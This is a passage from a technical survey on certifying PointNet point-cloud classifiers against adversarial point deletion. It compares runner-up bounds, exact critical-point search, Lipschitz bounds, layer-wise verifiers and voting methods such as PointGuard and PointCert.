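$$L_k(x) = \sum_{j \,:\, x_j = x} \max(w_j, 0)\,\big(u_j^{(1)}(S) - u_j^{(k+1)}(S)\big).$$

After k deletions, the margin is at least $w \cdot u(S) + b$ minus the sum of the k largest losses. Features with negative weights add nothing to the loss, because lowering them can only raise the margin.

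In the six-point cloud, all the weights are 1. For k = 1, the losses of a, c and e are 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting the largest gives a guaranteed margin of 5 − 2 = 3, which is the true worst case. For k = 2, the losses are 6, 4 and 5, and subtracting the two largest gives 5 − 6 − 5 = −6. This is better than −10 but still too low, because the formula counts a full drop from 9 to 3 for a and from 8 to 3 for e, and two deletions can't cause both.

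### Disjoint subsets

The previous section showed that k + 1 sufficient subsets with no points in common certify k deletions. For PointNet, a box gives a practical way to check that a subset is sufficient.

A non-empty subset A of S is sufficient if the head predicts class y everywhere in the box from u(A) to u(S). Any set T between A and S satisfies $u(A) \le u(T) \le u(S)$ in every feature, so u(T) lies in that box and the head also assigns T class y. If m disjoint subsets are sufficient, deleting any m − 1 points leaves at least one of them intact, so the class cannot change.

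The six-point cloud splits into {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}. The first subset has the same global feature as the full cloud, so its box is a single point with a margin of 5. The second has the global feature (8, 6, 6), and the margin on its box is at least 1. The cloud therefore has a certificate for one deletion.

This method can certify some predictions that the runner-up box cannot. Suppose a cloud has two points with features (10, 4) and (4, 10), and the classifier predicts "chair" when the pooled features add up to more than 13. Deleting either point leaves a sum of 14, so the method certifies the prediction against one deletion. The runner-up box fails because it includes (4, 4), whose sum is only 8.

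Runner-up values can show that a classification survives any one deletion even when no two disjoint subsets of points are each sufficient for it. Suppose three points have features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The runner-up value is 1 in every feature, so deleting one point never changes the global feature. If "chair" needs a sum above 2.5, no single point is sufficient, because each point's features sum to 2. Two disjoint subsets of three points can't both contain more than one point, so they can't both be sufficient.

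Adding points to a subset never lowers its pooled features or enlarges its box, so it makes sense to assign every point in the cloud to a group. Each group should be spread over the whole object, because a group containing only a chair's legs would probably get a different class from the full chair.

PointNet's accuracy on thinned clouds indicates how many groups are realistic. To certify 15 deletions with equal groups, a cloud of 1,024 points needs 16 groups of 64, and the network must classify every group correctly on its own. In tests by Dovrat and colleagues, the basic PointNet correctly classified only 49.4% of clouds with 64 well-spread points. Four groups of 256 would certify three deletions, and accuracy with 256 such points was 81.2%. The share of certified objects would be lower in both cases, since all the groups must pass and each box also contains other vectors.

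### Exact search over critical points

For very small k, we can compute the worst case exactly by running the corrected version of Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search up to k deletions. At every stage, the search tries deleting each current critical point.

The earlier proof that this search finds a smallest harmful deletion extends to every set D of at most k points. Once the search has deleted the points of D that become critical during the search, deleting the rest of D would not change the global feature, so the search has already evaluated the head on u(S \ D). The lowest margin it finds is therefore the exact worst case for up to k deletions, for any head. The proof uses only one winner per feature, so it also holds when points tie.

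With 475 critical points at every stage, the search evaluates the head about 475² ≈ 2 × 10⁵ times for k = 2 and 475³ ≈ 10⁸ times for k = 3. Many of these evaluations repeat the same set of deleted points in a different order. The search can avoid the repeats by trying the critical points in a numbered order and protecting each one from deletion in all later branches once it has been tried. In the six-point cloud, this leaves three single deletions and six pairs to check, out of 21 possible sets of one or two points.

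The following rough estimates assume a PointNet head with layers of 512, 256 and 40 units, which needs about 670,000 multiplications per evaluation. They also assume a processor that performs 10¹³ multiplications per second, and they exclude the time to update the global feature.

| Deletions | Evaluations with repeats | Without repeats | Time per object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁵ | 1 × 10⁵ | under 0.01 seconds |
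| 3 | 1 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 second |
| 4 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 4 hours |

Deleting a critical point can make other points critical, but this adds little to a search over two or three deletions. With 1,024 features and 475 critical points, each deletion adds at most about two new ones on average. Trying every triple in a cloud of 2,048 points would take about 80 times as many evaluations as the search needs. With the critical set, exact answers for two or three deletions therefore take little compute, but each further deletion multiplies the work by about a hundred.

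### Combining the search with bounds

The search can go deeper if a bound rules out whole branches. Suppose it has deleted some points and has r deletions left. If the margin is positive throughout the runner-up box for r further deletions, no deletions in that branch can change the class, so the search can skip it. Protected points tighten the box, because feature j can never fall below a protected point's value for that feature.

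The table shows the guaranteed margin in the six-point cloud for each method:

| Deletions | Runner-up box | Shared budget | One exact deletion, then the box | True worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −10 | −6 | −4 | −1 |

Using the shared-budget bound instead of the box after the first exact deletion raises the guaranteed margin for two deletions to −1, which is the true value.

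*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a search of this kind for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. An attacker may add or delete a limited number of edges. At each step, the search runs a fast test that may prove either that a harmful change exists or that none does. If the test is inconclusive, the search picks an undecided edge and examines both the case where the edge stays as it is and the case where the attacker changes it. The answer is exact because the test is always conclusive once no changes are left. In the worst case, the number of steps doubles with every undecided edge. Lu and colleagues still found that fast, incomplete tests worked better than general-purpose constraint solvers.

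A basic PointNet resembles such a network on a star-shaped graph, with every point linked to one central node that takes the maximum. Deleting a point then amounts to deleting its edge. This comparison is not from their paper, but it suggests that their methods could also apply to PointNet.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) takes the solver approach and was the first to give exact guarantees for graph networks that use a maximum. Each edge gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes it, and the total number of changes is limited. A deleted neighbour contributes a value of zero. For PointNet, one such variable per point would apply to all 1,024 features at once, so the solver would account for the shared budget exactly. Replacing a deleted point's features with zeros is correct if no feature can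 be negative, as after a ReLU. With negative features, the zeros could exceed the true maximum of the remaining points.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska also designed special bounds for the maximum, so their work may include a rule similar to the runner-up rule. Exact methods have so far handled only small networks. Lu and colleagues give three layers as a typical limit for graph networks, but a PointNet verifier would need to encode only the head, because deleting points doesn't change the features of the remaining ones.

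### Point spacing and Lipschitz constants

Another kind of certificate uses the positions of the points. Let $\rho_k$ be the largest distance from any point of S to its k-th nearest neighbour. If an attacker deletes k points, at most k − 1 of each deleted point's k nearest neighbours are also deleted. At least one neighbour therefore remains within $\rho_k$ of it, so the Hausdorff distance between S and the remaining cloud is at most $\rho_k$.

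The Lipschitz constant of a function, written Lip, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Nikolentzos and Skianis proved that a network with max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of at most √K · Lip(h) · Lip(γ) with respect to the Hausdorff distance. If the class scores move by a total distance ε, the gap between two of them changes by at most √2 ε. No k deletions can therefore change the class if

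$$\sqrt{2K}\;\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,\mathrm{Lip}(\gamma)\;\rho_k < m(S).$$

For 1,024 random points on a sphere of radius 1, the largest nearest-neighbour distance is typically about 0.17. With K = 1,024, certifying one deletion would require a margin of √2 × 32 × 0.17 ≈ 7.7, even if both Lipschitz constants were 1. With the usual softmax output, the network would have to assign its top class over 2,000 times the probability of the runner-up. If each of the five layers of h and the three layers of the head could double distances, multiplying their constants would give 2⁸ = 256, and the required margin would be almost 2,000.

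The factor √K comes from the same kind of looseness as the runner-up box. The proof bounds the change in each feature by the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of feature vectors, then allows all K features to change by that much at once.

Nikolentzos and Skianis also prove a result without the factor √K for sets of equal size. It uses the matching distance, which pairs the points of two sets and adds the distances within the pairs. Deletion changes the number of points, but max pooling ignores duplicates, so we can replace each deleted point with a copy of its nearest remaining neighbour. The resulting cloud has the same pooled features as the remaining points, and its matching distance from the original cloud is at most $k\rho_k$, so the factor √K becomes k.

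A closer look reduces the factor to √k. Each feature has one winner, and its drop is at most the difference in that feature between the winner and its replacement. Adding up the squared drops for each deleted point gives

$$\|u(S) - u(T)\|^2 \le \sum_{x \text{ deleted}} \|h(x) - h(x')\|^2 \le k\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)^2\rho_k^2,$$

where x′ is the nearest remaining neighbour of x. The required margins, with both Lipschitz constants equal to 1, are as follows:

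| Deletions | Typical $\rho_k$ | Factor √K | Factor k | Factor √k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 7.7 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The improvement is large, but the layers' constants remain a problem. If their product is 256, a certificate for one deletion would still need a margin of about 62.

Nikolentzos and Skianis tested their bounds on ModelNet40, using clouds of 100 points and small networks with 64 features, one layer before the pooling and one after it. They found the bounds for max pooling "very loose", even though they could compute the constants of both layers exactly. But they compared pairs of different objects rather than a cloud with a thinned copy of itself, so the test doesn't show how loose the bounds are for deletion.

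They also added one point to each test cloud, choosing the point farthest from the origin in the whole dataset. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points with max pooling and by 2.0 with mean pooling. The Hausdorff distance between the original and altered clouds helps to explain the drop, since it grows with the distance of the added point from the object. Deleting one point changes the cloud by a Hausdorff distance of at most $\rho_1$, so we can infer little about deletion from the accuracy lost by adding a point.

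Mean pooling has a stronger guarantee of this type for deletion too. Its natural distance is the earth mover's distance. Each cloud's weight is split equally among its points, and the distance is the average distance this weight must move to turn one cloud into the other. Deleting k of n points in a unit sphere moves a fraction k/n of the weight a distance of at most 2. With n = 1,024 and k = 10, the required margin is only 0.03 if both constants are 1, and about 7 if their product is 256. But a mean-pooled network may need a head with a larger constant. It was also less accurate in a separate comparison by Nikolentzos and Skianis, reaching 63.4% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 77.2% for max pooling.

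### Training for tighter certificates

Ordinary training does not penalise a network for having loose bounds of this kind. For the runner-up box, a natural remedy is to compute the guaranteed margin during training and add a penalty when the margin is too low. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports that training on interval bounds makes those bounds much tighter.

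Welbl and colleagues measured the effect for deleted words on two datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. An example counts as verified if the network classifies it correctly and the bounds prove that no deletion makes the network more confident.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI, standard | 77.2% | 2.8% |
| SNLI, interval bounds | 75.5% | 18.4% |
| MNLI, standard | 60.0% | 7.8% |
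| MNLI, interval bounds | 45.0% | 17.4% |

Accuracy fell slightly on SNLI but severely on MNLI. For SNLI sentences of up to 12 words, Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion. For the network trained on interval bounds, the bounds verified 19.3% of examples, close to the 20.7% that exhaustive checking found robust. For the network trained on harmful deletions found by a search, the bounds verified only 5.1%, although 31.9% were robust. The second network was more robust on these short sentences but much harder to certify, so a low certified score can result from loose bounds as much as from a fragile network.

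For the disjoint-subset certificate, training could instead give the network each cloud with a random division of it into groups, and raise the lowest margin over the groups' boxes. The same network must correctly classify the sparse groups, the full cloud and every cloud in between, so training only on sparse groups would not be enough. The PointNet that Dovrat and colleagues trained on 32 points did badly on full clouds.

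Training can't tighten the result of an exact search, but it can make the search faster by shrinking the critical set. With 50 critical points instead of 475, there are only about 2 million sets of five to check. Training produced critical sets of about this size in Meyer and Reitmann's front network. However, each critical point then supplies about 20 features, so deleting one may do more damage, and a network trained for fast search could end up with a smaller deletion radius.

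Lipschitz bounds improve if training limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Nikolentzos and Skianis warn that such limits may greatly reduce a network's expressive power (the range of functions it can represent). The limits also don't shrink the gaps between points, so a sparse scan would still have a large $\rho_k$.

### What an experiment would need to report

The main result should be certified accuracy for each k, the share of test objects that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves a deletion radius of at least k. The same network's accuracy under a strong attack that deletes k points is an upper limit on certified accuracy. Without that limit, a low certified accuracy could mean either loose bounds or a fragile network. For k up to 3, exact search can determine whether any deletion of k points changes the prediction for each object, which shows how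 many robust objects each faster bound fails to certify.

An experiment should also report the number of points per cloud, the number of features and the size of the critical sets. It should include clean accuracy, which training for certificates can lower, and computing time, which exact search can greatly increase. The proofs apply only if the experiment uses a PointNet without alignment networks and normalises each cloud before the deletion.

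A useful comparison would include methods that certify a majority vote over parts of the input. *PointGuard* (2021) and *PointCert* (2023) do this for point clouds, and *Text-CRS* (2023) certifies text classifiers against deleted words by random sampling. These methods certify the vote rather than the original network, so the comparison should report the clean accuracy of both.

The attacks by Zheng and by Wicker and Kwiatkowska limit certified accuracy on their ordinary PointNets to at most 44.3% for 200 deletions and 17.9% for 512. Certifying robustness to the loss of a whole region would therefore need a differently trained network as well as better bounds.

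## Verifiers and voting methods that certify point clouds

Published certificates for point clouds come from either verifiers or voting methods, neither of which uses the critical set. Verifiers compute bounds through a network's layers, much like the constructions in the previous section, but they cover moved points rather than deleted ones. Voting methods do cover deletion, but they certify a majority vote over small parts of the cloud instead of the original network.

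### Bounding a maximum over moving points

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud networks. It can prove that a PointNet without alignment networks keeps its prediction when an object rotates, twists or shears within set limits, or when every point shifts by up to ε along each axis. Because the points move, their features can change, so the verifier must apply interval and linear bounds to the per-point network as well as the head.

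Max pooling can lose much of this information. Suppose small shifts can change every feature value in the six-point cloud by up to 1. The first feature of a then lies between 8 and 10, and that of b between 7 and 9, so either point could have the maximum. DeepPoly, an earlier verifier for image networks, uses the constant 10 as the upper bound on the maximum. This bound is correct, but it does not change with a's value. When a's value is 8, the maximum is at most 9, but the bound is still 10.

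Lorenz and colleagues replace the constant with a linear bound taken from the convex hull of all the possible cases (the smallest convex region that contains them). The computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they pool the points in groups of up to ten and then pool the results. If one point is certain to have the highest value, the maximum equals that point's value and needs no approximation. This happens in the third feature, where e never falls below 7 and no other point exceeds 7.

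Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, get a sloping bound without computing a convex hull. Their verifier, MaxLin, needs only the two highest upper limits, $t_1$ and $t_2$. If the point with limit $t_1$ has value $x_1$ and lower limit $\ell_1$, and isn't certain to supply the maximum, then

$$\max_i x_i \le t_2 + \frac{t_1 - t_2}{t_1 - \ell_1}\,(x_1 - \ell_1).$$

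For the first feature in the example, the bound is 9 when a's value is 8, and rises to 10 when a's value is 10. The second-highest limit matters here because another point might overtake the winner, not because the winner might be deleted.

The table shows the share of correctly classified ModelNet40 objects that each method certified. The rotation results come from Lorenz and colleagues, and the shift results from Xiao and colleagues.

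| Points per cloud | Rotation by up to 3°: DeepPoly | Rotation by up to 3°: 3DCertify | Shifts of 0.005: DeepPoly | Shifts of 0.005: 3DCertify | Shifts of 0.005: MaxLin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% | 32.6% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% | – | – | – |

Better pooling bounds help, but every method certifies fewer objects as clouds grow and each maximum is taken over more points. Each team tested only 100 objects, so MaxLin's lead over 3DCertify at 64 points is about six objects. MaxLin also took 37 seconds per object, compared with 96 for 3DCertify.

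Training makes a bigger difference. For shifts of 0.01 and clouds of 64 points, Lorenz and colleagues certified none of the objects with ordinary training and 91.4% with training on interval bounds, which lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%. With 2,048 points, the same kind of training gave 94.9% certified and 77.4% accuracy, so a large pooling layer doesn't rule out useful certificates.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extended verification to the alignment networks with 3DVerifier. This is difficult because the alignment matrix changes along with the points it multiplies, so the verifier must bound a product of two uncertain quantities. For a five-layer network without alignment, using 1,024 points, they certified shifts averaging 0.0135, compared with 0.0085 for 3DCertify. An attack found harmful shifts averaging 0.0345.

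With alignment networks, the paper reports a surprisingly large average of 0.374 for a nine-layer network and doesn't explain the difference. The printed pooling rule is also wrong, because it uses the value of the point with the highest upper limit as an upper bound on the maximum. In the example that point is a. If a's value is 8 and b's is 9, the rule gives a bound of 8, but the maximum is 9. The constant 10 would be a correct bound. If the software follows the printed rule, its certificates are unreliable.

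### From moved points to deleted points

A certificate for shifts can imply one for deletions, although this connection doesn't appear in any of these papers. Under max pooling, we can again treat a deleted point as if it had moved onto a remaining neighbour. A certificate for shifts of up to ε therefore covers k deletions if every point's k-th nearest neighbour is within ε.

The certified shifts are too small for this to help. In the earlier example of 1,024 random points on a sphere, one deletion typically requires an ε of about 0.17, more than ten times the 0.0135 that Mu and colleagues certified without alignment networks. (Their 0.374 would be enough for ten deletions, if it is correct.)

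This route is also wasteful because it lets every point move, whereas deletion leaves the remaining points in place. A verifier designed for deletion would need bounds only from the pooling layer onwards. At that layer, the published verifiers use the value of one chosen point as a lower bound on the maximum, but this bound fails if an attacker deletes that point. The runner-up values from the previous section could serve as the lower bound instead, and the analysis of the head could stay the same.

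Lorenz and colleagues discuss critical sets only to point out that the invariance does not cover adversarial transformations. That objection is reasonable for rotation, which moves the critical points.

### Voting over random samples

*PointGuard* presents a method that works with any point cloud classifier. By default, the method draws 10,000 random samples of 16 points from a cloud of 2,048, classifies each sample, and outputs the most common class. If an attacker deletes only a few points, most samples don't contain any of them.

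Let s be the number of points per sample, and let $p_y$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that a random sample gets the winning class and the second most likely class. The vote survives any k deletions if

$$p_y - p_2 > 1 - \binom{n-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a sample contains at least one deleted point. Samples without deleted points have the same distribution as samples from the remaining cloud. At worst, all the samples with deleted points had voted for the winning class, so the lead must be larger than their share.

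With the default settings, the required lead is 33 percentage points for 50 deletions, 55 for 100 and 71 for 150. By the same formula, even a unanimous vote certifies only about 630 deletions. The guarantee is probabilistic because the method estimates the two probabilities from 10,000 samples. The chance of an incorrect certificate is at most 1 in 10,000 per object.

### Voting over fixed groups

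*PointCert* removes the randomness by using a hash function to divide the cloud into separate groups. The function turns each point's coordinates into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same point, and this number assigns the point to one of 400 groups. The clouds have 10,000 points, so each group has about 25. The network classifies each group, and the most common class becomes the prediction for the whole cloud.

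Deleting a point affects only its own group. At worst, that group's vote switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of L votes therefore certifies L/2 deletions, rounded down, with a small adjustment for how the method breaks ties. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 200 deletions.

The paper's main result is 79% certified accuracy when an attacker can add, delete or move up to 50 points. Moving a point can affect two groups, so this certificate requires a lead of about 200 votes. The same lead certifies 100 deletions, so certified accuracy for 100 deletions is also 79%.

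| Method | Points per cloud | Points deleted | Share of cloud | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 50 | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 100 | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 150 | 7.3% | 53.5% |
| PointCert | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 79% |

PointCert certifies more objects than PointGuard at 100 deletions, but it was tested on clouds about five times as dense. In the direct comparison in *PointCert*, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 0% for 50 arbitrary changes. PointGuard used samples of 256 points in that test, to match the two methods' accuracy on clean data. Such a sample from 10,000 points has a 73% chance of including at least one of 50 changed points. PointGuard's formula for moved points requires this chance to be below 50%, so the result would have been 0% with any network. Smaller samples let PointGuard tolerate more changes, but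 lower its clean accuracy.

Both methods work best when the network trains on small samples like those it will classify. For users who already have an ordinary classifier, *PointCert* also tests a second network that fills in each group's missing points before classification. Adding this network certified more objects than using the ordinary classifier directly, but fewer than retraining the classifier.

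The certificate also depends on preprocessing, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The hash uses exact coordinates, so re-centring the cloud after a deletion would move almost every point to a different group and invalidate the certificate.

### Are deletion attacks too weak?

*PointGuard* compares its certified accuracy with the accuracy of an undefended network under Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack. For deletion, the undefended network's accuracy under attack was sometimes higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy, so the paper concludes that existing deletion attacks are "not strong enough". *PointCert* reaches a similar conclusion because every method it tested did much better under deletion than under attacks that add or move points.

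They may be right, but this evidence is indirect. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the undefended network's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit on that of a different classifier, so the undefended network could be the more robust of the two. Deletion may also do less harm than addition.

*PointGuard* also compares its method with DUP-Net, the defence that removes outliers and then adds points. Under a deletion attack, DUP-Net's accuracy was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% after 50, 100 and 150 deletions, only three to four percentage points above PointGuard's certified accuracy. In the worst case, DUP-Net can therefore be at most slightly more accurate than PointGuard, and it may be much less accurate.

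*PointCert* also describes an attack on the votes. The attack finds critical points separately in each group or sample and deletes those it finds most often. After thousands of deletions, far more than the 200 that PointCert can certify, PointGuard was more accurate than PointCert because PointGuard's samples still had their full number of points, while PointCert's groups had shrunk.

### Certificates since 2023

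*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, November 2025) introduced FreqCert, the most recent certificate of this kind, which covers shifts but not deletions. The method links neighbouring points into a graph and measures how strongly each point responds to different graph frequencies. Low frequencies describe the overall shape and high frequencies describe fine detail. FreqCert then samples 32 overlapping subsets, each favouring a different range of frequencies, and takes a majority vote.

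FreqCert reports certificates for ℓ2 shifts of up to about 0.12, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared distances the points move. We can't convert these into deletion certificates by moving one point onto another, because that would change the graph.

The proof also has a gap and an algebraic error. It includes an argument that small shifts leave each point in its frequency range, but none that the network gives the shifted points the same class. It also multiplies by the square root of the number of frequencies where it should divide. With the paper's 128 frequencies, the printed radius is 64 times what the proof's own limits for single points allow.

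No deletion certificate from 2026 seems to have replaced PointGuard or PointCert. In July 2026, *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* still cited PointGuard as its example of certified robustness.

### Certifying the vote or the network

The six-point cloud shows why a certificate for a vote doesn't apply to the network. Suppose the groups are {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}, whose sums of 24 and 20 both give "chair". Deleting d lowers the second sum to 12, so the vote is tied and "chair" may lose. The network, applied to the five remaining points together, still predicts "chair" with the same score as before. The vote and the network can have different deletion radii, so anyone who relies on a voting certificate has to classify by vote.

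Voting also requires many runs of the network, 400 for PointCert and 10,000 for PointGuard. A basic PointNet could avoid much of this computation because a point's features are the same in every sample. The program could compute them once and repeat only the pooling and the head, although neither paper does this.

Voting has certified 50 to 150 deletions, whereas the exact search in the previous section becomes impractical after about five. Faster bounds from the pooled features might certify more, and they would work on an existing PointNet without changing its predictions. No published tests show how many deletions these bounds could certify in practice.

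The two approaches could also be combined. *PointGuard* and *PointCert* both prove that their certificates are the best possible without assumptions about the network, and *PointGuard* suggests using knowledge of the classifier as future work. PointCert, for example, counts a vote as lost if its group loses even one point. For a basic PointNet, we could instead test the removal of each point from each of the 400 groups, which takes about 10,000 runs of the head. If no removal changed a group's vote, an attacker would need to delete at least two points from a group to change its vote, and the certified number of deletions would at least double. Testing only the critical points would save little work, because with 1,024 features almost all of a group's 25 points are likely to be critical.
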